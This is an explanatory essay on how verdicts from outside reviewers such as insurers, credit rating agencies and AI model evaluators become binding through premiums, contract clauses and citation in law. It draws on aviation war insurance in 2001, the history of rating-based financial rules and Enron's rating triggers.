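# How outside safety reviews become binding: insurance, credit ratings and citation in law

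## How a verdict without legal power can bind

Private bodies judge much of the risk in modern economies. Credit rating agencies grade the debts of companies and governments, insurers decide which aircraft to cover and on what terms, industry auditors inspect airlines, and a few organisations test AI models for dangerous abilities. Each of these is an outside reviewer, a body that assesses a firm's safety or risk but is not part of the firm and has no legal power over it. Its judgment, or verdict, may be a rating, a certificate, an audit opinion or a refusal.

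A verdict can constrain people even when they may lawfully disregard it. Investors may buy a bond that every agency grades as poor, but a poor grade can leave the bond unsold. Insurers cannot order an airline to ground its aircraft, but in September 2001 a decision by insurers nearly stopped most of the world's airlines.

On 17 September, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington, aviation insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they would cancel cover for liability from acts of war. They offered a replacement that paid at most $50 million for harm to people and property outside the aircraft, FlightGlobal reported. The banks and leasing companies that financed or owned the aircraft required at least $1 billion. Insurers wanted $1.25 a passenger for the smaller cover, though war cover had cost about 2 cents a passenger months earlier. British flights would have stopped for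 lack of sufficient cover, according to Insurance Times, if the government had not backed a new company, Troika, to provide the rest for at least 30 days. Most other governments made similar promises. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, convened a meeting on the problem that December. The report of ICAO's *Special Group on Aviation War Risk Insurance* (2001) notes that some states could not afford such guarantees and some ground-handling firms still had no cover at all.

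The insurers had not forbidden any flights. Their notice contained no finding about any particular airline, since careful and careless carriers faced the same deadline. The episode is therefore good evidence that a private decision can have great force, but it provides no evidence that accurate judgments have such force. The force can also disappear quickly, as it did when governments supplied a substitute and the insurers' refusal no longer grounded anyone.

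### Authority, persuasion and practical force

A firm might do what a reviewer wants because the law obliges it to, because the reviewer has convinced it, or because the consequences of refusing are too severe. The first two reasons correspond to what philosophers call practical and theoretical authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes a practical authority's directives as reasons for action and a theoretical authority's judgments, such as a doctor's diagnosis, as reasons for belief. Most theorists add that a legitimate authority's directives are content-independent, meaning that the duty to follow them comes from who issued them, whatever they require. A government regulator that grounds an aircraft claims practical authority, while a rating agency has at most theoretical authority.

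Practical force is the cost a firm bears for ignoring a verdict that it is legally free to ignore. A firm with a poor credit rating pays a higher interest rate even if its finance director thinks the agency misread the accounts, and the director has no duty to agree with the agency. As with a legal penalty, the firm bears the cost whether or not the verdict is right. But unlike a driver who pays a speeding fine, a firm that pays a higher premium and skips the repair its insurer wanted has not broken the law.

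The freedom to ignore a verdict can be worth very little, though. David Hume argued against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He imagined a man carried aboard a ship against his will, who can escape the captain's commands only by jumping into a stormy sea. An airline that leased its fleet had roughly as little choice in September 2001.

### Three routes to force

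An insurer can change its price or its cover. When war escalated in the Middle East in 2026, aviation insurers largely negotiated extra premiums with airlines instead of issuing formal notices (Rosanes, 2026, *How aviation risk cover survived the Middle East conflict intact*).

A private contract can make a verdict binding by including terms that depend on it. In 2001, aircraft financing terms required at least $1 billion of insurance cover, so an insurer's decision about how much of its own money to risk could threaten an airline's use of its aircraft.

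A verdict without legal power can become binding when a law cites it, an arrangement known as regulatory citation. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using private credit ratings in 1975 to enforce its net capital rule, which governs the financial cushion brokerages must hold.

These routes differ in whom they bind and how easily someone can close them. A contract binds only its parties, and a lender who wants to keep a customer can waive a clause. An insurer can change its price at renewal, or within a week if the policy has a notice clause like the one from 2001. A citation in law stays in force until officials amend it, and it applies even to firms that never agreed to be bound.

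Contractual and legal requirements also reinforce one another. ICAO's group noted that by December 2001 several states were demanding proof of sufficient war liability cover before an airline could enter their airspace, so a gap in private insurance now had a legal consequence as well as a contractual one. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a similar process in US fire safety. Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Governments nearly always do, because insurers grade each community on how rigorously it enforces the codes and set prices accordingly.

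CSIS goes further, arguing that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity that nobody will insure is in effect prohibited. That is plausible for a small supplier, whose customers will routinely refuse to deal with it without proof of insurance. It is less plausible for a company that can pay its own losses, though how much less depends on how large those losses could be.

### The cost of ignoring a verdict

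A simple test captures those sums. A firm complies with a verdict when

extra premium + lost contracts + expected legal loss > cost of compliance

The expected legal loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Customers who leave because they read the verdict count as lost contracts, even if no clause required them to leave.

Suppose a reviewer tells a manufacturer that its product needs a safety fix costing $4 million. If the firm ignores the verdict, it will pay $1 million more for insurance and lose contracts worth $2 million. That total of $3 million is less than the cost of the fix, so the firm ignores the verdict. Then a legislature passes a law that cites the reviewer's findings, and a firm that disregards them has a 30% chance of losing $10 million. This adds an expected legal loss of 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million. Ignoring the verdict now has an expected cost of $6 million,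 so the firm makes the fix.

The reviewer has done nothing different in the second case, and it may have no more expertise and no better evidence. The inequality depends on the firm's own estimate of the risk, not on whether the reviewer's finding is correct. With $10 million at stake, changing the product is worthwhile only if the firm puts that risk above 10%, so managers who put it at 5% will leave the product as it is, whether or not there is a law.

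The test also leaves out the firm's option of seeking a more lenient verdict, which matters a good deal for the reviewer's honesty. Before the law, a clean report on the unfixed product would have saved the manufacturer the 3 million that ignoring the verdict cost. After the law, it saves the 4 million that the fix costs. Giving a verdict force therefore raises what a firm would gain from a lenient reviewer, and the increase is larger when the fix is more expensive.

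### How insurance works

An insurer charges a premium and promises to cover certain losses up to a limit. Underwriting is its decision whether to take on a risk, on what conditions and at what price. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover, such as losses caused by war. A condition of cover is a requirement that the policyholder must meet for the insurer to pay, such as a minimum number of flying hours for the pilot. Neither clause physically prevents anything, so a pilot with too few hours can still take off, and the breach may matter only when somebody makes a claim.

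That delay is partly deliberate. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in a Cato Institute article condensed from their 2012 paper *Outsourcing Regulation*, explain that checking every application in full would be expensive. Insurers check some things at the start, for example with site surveys, but they take many answers on trust and look closely only at applicants who later claim. If an insurer then finds a material falsehood that it relied on, it can rescind the policy and pay nothing. This threat encourages truthful answers at low cost, but Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that an insurer could also ask vague questions to have an excuse to rescind later.

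Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, so the decision to cover a policyholder can rest with a company the policyholder has never dealt with. In March 2026 reinsurers cancelled war cover for Iran and the Persian Gulf, and shipping insurers passed the cancellation on. *Notice of Cancellation in respect of non-mutual War Risk Business* (Mertens, 2026) gave some customers of the marine insurer West 72 hours' notice of a new exclusion and cited the reinsurers' withdrawal as the reason. The large marine insurers pool their biggest claims and reinsure them together, so once the reinsurers give notice, the insurers must cancel too or carry the risk themselves (gCaptain, 2026). Aviation cover fared differently in the same conflict. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the London insurance market, surveyed the leading insurers of aviation war risk, and all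 who replied were still willing to provide cover.

The standard objection to relying on insurers to promote safety is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else will pay for the loss. Suppose the invented manufacturer buys a policy that would pay the whole $10 million. Its own expected legal loss drops to zero, ignoring the verdict costs $3 million again, and it doesn't make the fix. If the insurer can tell whether a firm has made the fix, it will charge a firm that hasn't about $3 million more, the amount it expects to pay out, and ignoring the verdict costs $6 million again. If the insurer can't tell, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same, and the incentive disappears. An outside reviewer's verdict can therefore be worth money to an insurer, because it can help tell these firms apart.

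Ben-Shahar and Logue think insurers often can tell, and that differentiated premiums work much like a tax on carelessness: each firm sees how much a precaution would save on its premium and takes the ones that are worth the cost. They report that American car insurers often take 20% off the premium for drivers who install a Lojack tracking device. They also think competition helps, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can undercut its rivals. Critics think competition has the opposite effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives examples supporting both views, including insurers that enforced private safety codes and insurers that underpriced risk to gain market share or encouraged clients to treat safety as box-checking. Trout concludes that insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates, and that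 this is most likely for catastrophic accidents that injure people other than the firm's customers. The condition is hard to dispute, but Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, which is a reason for some caution about the conclusion.

A judgment-proof firm cannot pay the damages it may cause, so the threat of damages does little to deter it. If the manufacturer would go bankrupt after paying $3 million of the $10 million in damages, its expected legal loss is 0.3 × $3 million = $0.9 million. Ignoring the verdict then costs it $3.9 million in total, so it skips the $4 million fix after all. Compulsory insurance can restore the deterrent if the insurer is liable for the full loss and sets its premium accordingly. A low insurance limit does not by itself make a firm judgment-proof. CSIS cites reports that the AI developer OpenAI could obtain only about $300 million of cover, but also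 notes that its competitor Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

### Credit ratings and reviews of AI models

A credit rating is an agency's assessment of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* calls ratings "opinions about credit risk". The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* gives the typical scale, which runs from AAA through AA, A, BBB, BB and so on down to D, for default. Ratings of BBB- or higher (Baa3 or higher at Moody's, one of the largest agencies) are investment grade, and many rules and contracts use that threshold. The grades mostly rank borrowers against one another. They don't guarantee payment, since AAA debts sometimes default, and they don't address whether a bond is worth its price.

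Credit rating agencies registered with the SEC are called nationally recognized statistical rating organizations, or NRSROs. There were ten in March 2024, and the three largest, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, took 91% of the revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service. The SEC examines these agencies, but the law bars it from regulating the substance of their ratings or the methods behind them. A rule that cites a rating therefore gives legal force to an opinion whose content the SEC cannot regulate. The rule also gives the rating a value separate from any information it contains, which the law professor Frank Partnoy calls a regulatory licence. The borrower often pays for the rating, including at the largest agencies, and the SEC warns that an agency may then rate too generously to keep the client.

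Outside review of AI models is much younger and has no common scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most of it relies on public information and that developers that grant deeper access largely set the terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced places for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The reviewers publish their conclusions, though in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

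## Credit ratings written into financial rules, 1931 to 2008

Bond ratings, like today's reviews of AI models, began without any official standing. In 1909 John Moody, a Wall Street analyst, began selling investors a manual that rated American railroad bonds. By 1924 three more publishers, Poor's, Standard Statistics and Fitch, were selling ratings, and Moody's covered nearly the whole US bond market, according to Partnoy's *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). Investors who thought the ratings were worthless could stop buying the manuals.

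### From a manual to a bank rule

In 1930 Gustav Osterhus of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked out a way to combine the credit ratings of a bank's bonds into a single score for the safety of its bond portfolio. In September 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks, made ratings affect how banks valued their bonds. Banks could go on valuing bonds rated BBB or higher at the price they had paid, but they had to write off part of the value of lower-rated bonds. This mattered a good deal because bond prices were falling. A bank that had paid $100 for a bond now worth $70 could still show $100 in its books if the bond was rated BBB. If it was rated BB, the bank had to record part of the $30 loss.

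The agencies' record at the time was poor. They had not foreseen the collapse in bond prices after 1929, and one railroad bond that all four gave their top grade that year was in default by 1934.

On 15 February 1936 the Comptroller went further and barred banks from buying bonds that were mainly speculative. Banks had to use "recognized rating manuals" to determine which bonds were speculative, and in doubtful cases they needed the support of two. Of about 2,000 publicly traded bonds, more than 1,000 did not qualify. The Missouri Bankers Association protested that handing this judgment to private agencies was "wholly unwarranted by their records in the past". The Comptroller, J.F.T. O'Connor, replied to critics in May that a bank's directors were still responsible for its investments and that his office did not intend to delegate that judgment. Regulators dropped the phrase about rating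 manuals in 1938 but kept the line between investment-grade and speculative bonds, so the agencies' grades remained the working standard, as White (2013) notes in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*.

Companies whose bonds the 1936 rule excluded lost banks as customers, even though the rule placed no duty on the companies. This was a serious loss, since banks held more than a fifth of all non-Treasury bonds in 1945. Other investors now had a reason to check ratings too, because ratings showed which bonds banks could buy. Agencies had previously rated bonds only after their sale, but companies soon wanted ratings beforehand.

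Over the following decades, state insurance regulators tied the capital that insurers had to hold to the ratings of their bonds. Ratings entered pension regulation after a 1974 federal law.

### The SEC decides whose ratings count

None of these rules specified which agencies qualified. That became a problem when the SEC revised its net capital rule for brokerages, a change it proposed in 1973 and adopted in 1975. When a brokerage calculates its net capital, or financial cushion, it must subtract a percentage, called a haircut, from the market value of its securities. With a 10% haircut, $100 million of bonds counts as $90 million. The SEC wanted smaller haircuts for investment-grade bonds because it considered them easier to sell and steadier in price.

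But if the SEC accepted any agency's ratings, a brokerage could reduce its haircuts by using a firm that sold AAA ratings to anyone who paid. White calls this imaginary firm the "bogus XYZ Rating Co." To prevent this, the SEC created the category of nationally recognized statistical rating organization (NRSRO) and immediately put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. Bank, insurance and pension regulators soon used the category in their own rules.

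The SEC never defined the term, though, or published criteria for joining. Applicants requested the designation and sometimes waited years for an answer. If the SEC's staff approved, they sent a "no-action" letter promising not to recommend enforcement against brokerages that used the applicant's ratings. They issued no press release and told the new NRSRO in the letter not to advertise itself as one. The SEC admitted four more agencies between 1975 and 2000, but by 2000 mergers had reduced the total to the original three.

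White considers this a serious barrier to competition, and the reasoning seems sound. Regulated investors had little use for ratings that didn't count under the rules, and issuers had little reason to deal with an agency whose ratings those investors ignored. A new agency therefore needed the designation to win customers, yet when the SEC later tried to define an NRSRO, it asked for evidence that the market already accepted the agency.

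Meanwhile, laws and regulations cited ratings more often. A 1984 federal law on mortgage securities required a rating in the top two categories from at least one NRSRO. A 1989 law stopped savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, from buying bonds below investment grade. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* counts more than 100 state statutes that refer to NRSRO ratings. By 1999, Partnoy could find over 1,000 references in securities regulation and related documents alone.

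### What a notch was worth

Money market funds take savings that people treat almost as cash and lend them for short periods, often by buying commercial paper, the short-term debt of large companies. After several issuers of commercial paper defaulted in 1989 and 1990, the SEC tightened its rules for the funds. From 1991 a fund could put no more than 5% of its assets into "second-tier" paper, which lacked the rating agencies' top short-term grade, and no more than 1% into any one company's second-tier paper.

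Partnoy relies here on a 1992 study by two Federal Reserve economists, Leland Crabbe and Mitchell Post. Money funds' holdings of second-tier paper fell from $24.7 billion in the second half of 1989 to $23 million at the end of 1991. Between June 1990, just before the SEC proposed the limits, and February 1991, the extra yield on second-tier paper rose from 0.21 to 0.47 percentage points. Top-tier companies, by contrast, borrowed more on average.

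The rule did not cause all of this. Crabbe and Post acknowledge that a recession and the defaults could also have widened the gap. The funds cut their second-tier holdings to about 0.01% of assets, though the SEC allowed 5%, so their managers must have had another concern as well, perhaps bad publicity.

The effect on insurers is easier to calculate. State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which sorts bonds into six classes according to their ratings. An insurer must then set aside capital equal to a fixed percentage of each bond's value. The percentages that Partnoy reports for the late 1990s give these amounts for a $100 million holding:

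| Rating | NAIC class | Capital factor | Capital for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to A- | 1 | 0.3% | $0.3 million |
| BBB+ to BBB- | 2 | 1.0% | $1.0 million |
| BB+ to BB- | 3 | 2.0% | $2.0 million |
| B+ to B- | 4 | 4.5% | $4.5 million |
| CCC+ to C- | 5 | 10.0% | $10.0 million |
| D, or near default | 6 | 30.0% | $30.0 million |

If an agency lowers a bond from BBB to BBB-, the capital the insurer must hold against it stays at $1 million. A further downgrade to BB+ doubles that to $2 million, although the agency may consider the second downgrade no bigger than the first. Suppose the insurer's shareholders want a return on the extra $1 million that is 10 percentage points a year higher than what it earns in reserve. The second downgrade then costs the insurer $100,000 a year, so the bond has to yield 10 basis points more to be worth holding. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and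 Goetzmann, 2009) reports a larger increase for US life insurers, which had to hold more than three times as much capital for a BB bond as for a BBB one.

Basel II, a 2004 agreement among international supervisors on bank capital, extended the practice to other countries. It let national regulators allow banks to use approved agencies' ratings to calculate how much capital they needed. Moody's, S&P and Fitch dominated the approved group. As with insurers, a bank holding a lower-rated bond generally needed more capital to back it.

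### Partnoy's case that the rules made the ratings valuable

A good rating clearly had a price by the 1990s. Partnoy's question is whether anyone was paying for the information in it.

The argument starts with evidence that ratings contained little information worth paying for. George Pinches and Clay Singleton studied 207 changes in corporate bond ratings between 1950 and 1972 and found that share prices had reflected the news about a year and a half before the ratings changed. Richard Cantor and Frank Packer, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that eight publicly available statistics predicted 86% of the variation in the ratings of national governments. Agencies did not independently verify what issuers told them, and Partnoy doubts that modestly paid analysts, each covering up to 35 companies, regularly saw something the rest of the market had missed.

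Yet demand for ratings grew sharply. Partnoy estimates that the agencies' staff multiplied more than tenfold in about a decade. Issuers typically paid two or three basis points of the amount they borrowed, or $20,000 to $30,000 on a $100 million bond. The financial division of S&P's parent company had an operating margin of almost 30%. If the agencies were selling information that investors already had, competition should have eroded such margins.

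Partnoy infers that the rating agencies were selling regulatory licences, in effect the right to favourable treatment under the rules. The timing seems to fit, since ratings became more important after the bank rules of the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s. The agencies struggled in the 1940s and 1950s, when regulators added no major new uses for ratings. The evidence from Europe seems to fit too, since companies there faced fewer rules that relied on ratings and often did without one. As late as 1989, S&P rated only 35 British corporations.

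A hypothetical meat inspector shows how requiring ratings by law can weaken the incentive to rate accurately. While buyers are free to ignore the inspector's Grade A seal, they will keep paying for it only if it is accurate. If the Department of Agriculture then forbids people to buy meat without the seal and lets only a few approved inspectors award it, buyers need the seal even when it is inaccurate. An inspector can pass meat full of fat and filler and keep the business unless the department withdraws its approval, so the inspector's reputation now matters mostly with the department.

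### The case for reputation

Partnoy argued against the usual explanation at the time, that agencies prosper because investors trust them. On that view, an agency that sells one false grade earns one fee but risks many future fees, so it has good reason to be accurate as long as the expected loss is larger than the gain.

The years before 1931 are the best evidence for this view. Nobody had to use ratings and new agencies could enter the market easily, yet investors still bought the manuals. In the 1920s one investment trust wrote Moody's grades into the terms that limited what it could hold. White, who wants regulators to stop relying on ratings, agrees that the agencies were passing a market test in this period.

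On the reputation view, Partnoy's argument from timing also has a weakness, because new rules and new demand for ratings could have had a common cause. The crash of 1929 frightened investors as well as regulators, and so did the railroad company Penn Central's default on $82 million of commercial paper in 1970. Frightened investors want more research on borrowers. Partnoy makes the same point about the financial crisis of 1837, after which a bankrupt silk merchant's customer records became the basis of the first American credit agency.

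The claim that ratings contained little information is also too strong. Cantor and Packer found that changes in governments' ratings moved prices. Bongaerts and colleagues report that between 2000 and 2008, rating changes by Moody's and S&P, especially downgrades, were associated with changes in yields across the whole rating scale. Partnoy replies that a downgrade can itself lower a bond's price, even if it contains no new information. This is convincing when the downgrade moves a bond across a regulatory threshold, but less so when a bond falls from BBB to BBB- and stays in the same NAIC class.

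Ratings may matter both as information and because financial rules rely on them. Regulators in 1931 turned to the agencies because banks already consulted them, and the rules then protected the position the agencies had earned through their reputation. A case in which an agency's legal status changes but its opinions don't would separate the two explanations. If ratings matter only as information, bond prices should hardly react to the change.

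### Two tests with bond yields

One such case came in February 2003, when the SEC designated a fourth NRSRO, the Canadian agency Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). DBRS was already rating companies that also had ratings from the existing NRSROs. Investors already had access to its ratings, but the designation made them count under the rules.

Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, compared companies that DBRS rated higher than its rivals did with companies that it rated the same or lower. After the designation, a company's cost of borrowing fell by 39 basis points for each notch by which DBRS rated it above the rivals' ratings. On $100 million of debt, that saves $390,000 a year, many times the usual fee for a rating.

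According to White, the SEC designated DBRS to gain time with Congress, which was angry that Moody's and S&P had rated the energy company Enron investment grade until five days before its bankruptcy. If so, the designation did not reflect a sudden improvement in DBRS's work, so its timing helps the study.

Two facts count against the explanation that yields changed because the SEC's approval made investors trust DBRS more. First, many bond professionals doubted that DBRS would matter, according to GlobalCapital's *Can Dominion Make A Difference?*, which put DBRS's staff at 41 analysts, against 800 at Moody's and 1,000 at S&P. Second, the effect came from cases where the DBRS rating was better than the others. If investors had come to trust DBRS more, they should also have demanded higher yields from the companies it rated worse. The asymmetry makes more sense if a good DBRS rating could now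 satisfy a rule and investors could easily disregard a bad one.

Bongaerts and colleagues studied Fitch's role using a sample of bonds from 2000 to 2008. Almost every large US corporate bond in the sample had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, and Fitch's was usually the third. When agencies disagreed about a bond, the NAIC and Basel II rules both used the lower of two ratings or the middle of three.

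If Moody's rates a bond Baa3, just above the investment-grade line, and S&P rates it BB+, just below, the lower rating counts and the bond is speculative. If Fitch then rates it BBB-, the middle of the three ratings counts and the bond becomes investment grade. If Fitch instead rates it BB-, the middle rating is still BB+ and the issuer loses only the fee. Under this rule, a third rating could therefore raise a bond's regulatory rating but never lower it, and about a quarter of the Fitch ratings that issuers added did raise it.

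When Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, Fitch's rating could break the tie. The bond's yield fell by 40 basis points if Fitch rated it investment grade and did not change if Fitch rated it lower. Away from the investment-grade line, Fitch's ratings had no detectable effect on yields. They also added no significant information about defaults over the following year beyond what was in the Moody's and S&P ratings. Companies were more likely to get a Fitch rating when it could break a tie at the investment-grade line, but not when the agencies disagreed elsewhere on the scale.

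This strongly supports Partnoy's view of the value of an extra rating, but gives much weaker support to his view of ratings in general. In the same study, Moody's ratings predicted defaults best, closely followed by S&P's. Investors seem to have learned something from the two largest agencies' ratings and used the third mainly to settle which side of the line a bond was on.

Issuers chose whether to approach Fitch, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't in ways that also affected yields. Bongaerts and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by studying changes in yields and modelling when issuers added the rating, but they still call it a significant concern. The law also doesn't account for all of the 40 basis points, because many pension and mutual funds had charters that restricted speculative bonds, and prominent bond indices left those bonds out. Institutions with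 some restriction based on ratings held more than half of all corporate bonds, but public rules accounted for only some of those restrictions.

### Who pays for the rating

Moody sold ratings to investors. Between the late 1960s and early 1970s, the agencies began to charge issuers instead and made the ratings free to the public. Cheap photocopying was probably one reason, since a manual that customers can copy is hard to sell. Penn Central's default had also made issuers more eager to prove that they were financially sound. White suggests that the rules also contributed, because issuers needed ratings before banks and insurers could buy their bonds, which gave the agencies captive customers. By the 1990s, about 95% of the agencies' revenue came from issuers.

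Issuers could now threaten to take their business elsewhere, and people saw the conflict of interest at the time. In 1968 a *New York Times* reporter asked an S&P vice president whether charging municipal borrowers might create a conflict, and the vice president thought not. Agencies could also pressure issuers, because they could publish low ratings that nobody had ordered. Moody's insisted on its right to issue unsolicited ratings, and a director at a competitor called the practice "tantamount to blackmail".

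The conflict of interest did little visible harm for about 20 years. White knows of no notable case in the 1980s or 1990s of an agency giving in to an issuer, and cites research suggesting that rating standards became stricter from the 1970s into the 2000s. This was probably because no single company mattered much to an agency. Moody's rated about 20,000 issuers, so losing one would have made little difference. Most large companies also wanted ratings from both Moody's and S&P, so they had little leverage over either.

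Issuers can get generous ratings without threatening anyone, though. In rating shopping, an issuer collects opinions from several agencies, often in private, and pays to publish only the most favourable. Suppose three honest agencies are each equally likely to rate a bond one notch too high, correctly, or one notch too low, and that their errors are independent. The best of the three ratings is too high unless none of them erred upwards, which gives a probability of

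1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%

On average the published rating is two-thirds of a notch too generous, and no analyst has shaded a judgment.

Investors who understand this can mentally lower every published rating by the same amount, and the issuer then gains nothing from shopping. Capital rules include no such correction, so a BBB- rating counts as investment grade however the issuer obtained it. The Fitch results fit this pattern. Fitch's added ratings tended to be more favourable than those of Moody's and S&P, but investors did not generally accept lower yields because of them. The ratings were most generous around the investment-grade line, where a favourable one changed how the rules treated the bond. Bongaerts and colleagues regard this as suggestive evidence of shopping at that line and found none elsewhere.

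In a 1995 speech to an SEC audience, which Partnoy quotes, Moody's executive Thomas McGuire explained why an insurer might be content with an inflated rating. The issuer sells its debt, the agency and the investment bank collect their fees, and the insurer holds a risky, high-yielding bond with little capital behind it. McGuire argued that the agency doesn't even lose credibility, "because there is no one to be misled". Partnoy thinks Moody's may have expected to do well under open competition, so McGuire's account may have been self-interested, but it describes the incentives accurately.

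### Mortgage securities

These incentives became much stronger when the agencies began rating large volumes of mortgage securities. The issuer of a mortgage security pools hundreds or thousands of home loans and passes the borrowers' payments on to investors. Until the late 1990s, nearly all these securities came from the government agency Ginnie Mae or the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guaranteed investors against default. Banks that issued their own could not offer a comparable guarantee. Investors could not examine thousands of borrowers themselves, so the banks needed an outside agency's rating to reassure them.

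The banks obtained high ratings by dividing each pool into slices, called tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. Suppose the top tranche has first claim on $80 million of a $100 million pool of loans. Its investors lose money only if losses on the pool exceed 20%. If borrowers default for unrelated reasons, such as illness or divorce, losses in a large pool will stay close to their average, perhaps 5%, and the top tranche is very safe. But if house prices fall everywhere at once, many borrowers default together and losses can pass 20%. The rating therefore depends heavily on how closely the agency expects defaults to move together.

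The agencies had to estimate this from a period with little useful evidence. US house prices rose by about 125% between 1997 and 2006, while consumer prices rose by 28%. According to White, many people in the housing market believed that house prices could only go up. Anyone who believed this would have thought a nationwide wave of defaults very unlikely. The Congressional Research Service reports a common view that the three agencies misjudged how likely prices were to fall, how many defaults a fall would cause, and how much one default raised the chance of others.

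A bank that assembled mortgage securities also had more influence over a rating agency than a manufacturer did, because it could bring one deal after another and threaten to take them elsewhere. It could redesign a deal to suit the agency's method. Partnoy describes an early example from the 1990s, when S&P wanted to rate a trust of speculative bonds by the bond most likely to default, but bankers found ways around this and got a higher rating. The 1984 law on mortgage securities required a high rating from at least one NRSRO, so a bank that shopped around needed only one agency to agree.

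Moody's earned about 28% of its revenue from structured finance, the business that includes these securities, in 1998 and about 43% in 2006. The 2006 amount, $881 million, was more than the company's total revenue in 2001. In 2007 Moody's reportedly rated about 94% of the $190 billion in new collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackage tranches of other securities into new tranches.

Those figures show that the agencies had a motive for lenient ratings, but not how much of the leniency came from that motive and how much from honest error about house prices. The two are hard to separate because an agency that profits from believing an optimistic model will not look hard for its faults. The issuer-pays model can't be the whole explanation, because the same agencies, paid in the same way and cited in the same rules, had rated corporate bonds for decades without a comparable collapse.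 Since then, their customers had gained bargaining power and the product had become harder to check.

When house prices fell, the rating agencies downgraded many mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Many securities went from AAA to below investment grade, which increased the capital insurers had to hold against them. An insurer with $100 million of such a security needed $0.3 million of capital while it was rated AAA and, on the factors Partnoy gives, $10 million once it reached CCC. Holders had to raise capital or sell when both were hardest to do, and downgrades also led to demands for cash under private contracts that cited the same ratings.

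## Rating triggers in private contracts: Enron and AIG

A rating trigger is a contract clause that requires payment, collateral or other action when a rating falls below a stated level. Lenders and trading partners write triggers to protect themselves, and the triggers work without any regulator. The rating agency doesn't sign the contract and may not know it exists.

A lender has good reason to want a rating trigger. After making a ten-year loan, it can't easily demand more security if the borrower later looks weaker. A trigger lets it do so based on the borrower's credit rating, without having to prove anything about the borrower's finances.

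### How a trigger works

The parties choose which agencies' ratings count, the minimum grade, and what happens if the firm's rating falls below it. The firm may then have to pay a higher interest rate, repay the debt at once, or post collateral, meaning cash or securities that the other party can keep if the firm fails to pay. The other party may also gain the right to end the contract.

Suppose an invented power trader, Northfield, has a contract that has gone badly and would owe its trading partner $500 million if the contract ended today. That sum is the partner's exposure. The partner is willing to leave some of it unsecured, but less as Northfield's rating falls:

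collateral due = exposure − unsecured allowance

| Northfield's rating | Unsecured allowance | Collateral due | Extra demand at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A- | $400 million | $100 million | – |
| BBB+ | $350 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| BBB | $300 million | $200 million | $50 million |
| BBB- | $200 million | $300 million | $100 million |
| BB+ | $0 | $500 million | $200 million |

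The step from BBB- to BB+ costs four times as much as the step from A- to BBB+. If Northfield has ten such contracts, losing investment grade costs it $2 billion, and all ten partners can ask for the money on the same day because their contracts all use the same rating.

Collateral can also rise without a downgrade. If power prices move and the exposure grows to $600 million while Northfield is still rated BBB, it owes $300 million of collateral instead of $200 million. A downgrade to BBB- would then add another $100 million.

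### Enron's last five weeks

Enron made much of its profit from trading energy, and its trading partners had to trust it to deliver or pay months later. Its former president, Greg Whalley, told Senate investigators that the business model did not exist without an investment-grade credit rating. *Enron's Credit Rating* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 2003) describes several agreements under which a downgrade counted as a default or required Enron to post large amounts of cash collateral.

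Three debts linked to Enron's partnerships also had rating triggers, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002). A $690 million note became payable on demand if S&P cut Enron to BBB-, which is still investment grade. Enron had to repay two larger debts, $2.4 billion at the Osprey trust and $915 million at the Marlin trust, if both its share price fell below a set level and any of the three big agencies rated it below investment grade.

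Osprey's trigger required Enron's share price to fall below $59.78, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron faces Nov. 26 deadline on partnership collateral*. The price fell below that level in May 2001, and from then on only Enron's credit rating prevented the $2.4 billion demand. On 24 October the investment bank CSFB (2001) still thought a trigger event unlikely, because all three agencies rated Enron three notches above speculative grade.

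By then Enron had announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that partnerships run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, hid losses and debt. On 25 October Enron drew its entire $3 billion bank credit line, and the downgrades began four days later.

| Date in 2001 | Rating action | Effect on the three debts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | Moody's: Baa1 to Baa2 | None |
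| 1 November | S&P: BBB+ to BBB | None |
| 5 November | Fitch: BBB+ to BBB- | None |
| 9 November | Moody's to Baa3, S&P to BBB- | $690 million payable on demand |
| 28 November | Moody's to B2, S&P to B-, Fitch to CC | Rating condition met on $2.4 billion and $915 million |
| 2 December | Enron files for bankruptcy | |

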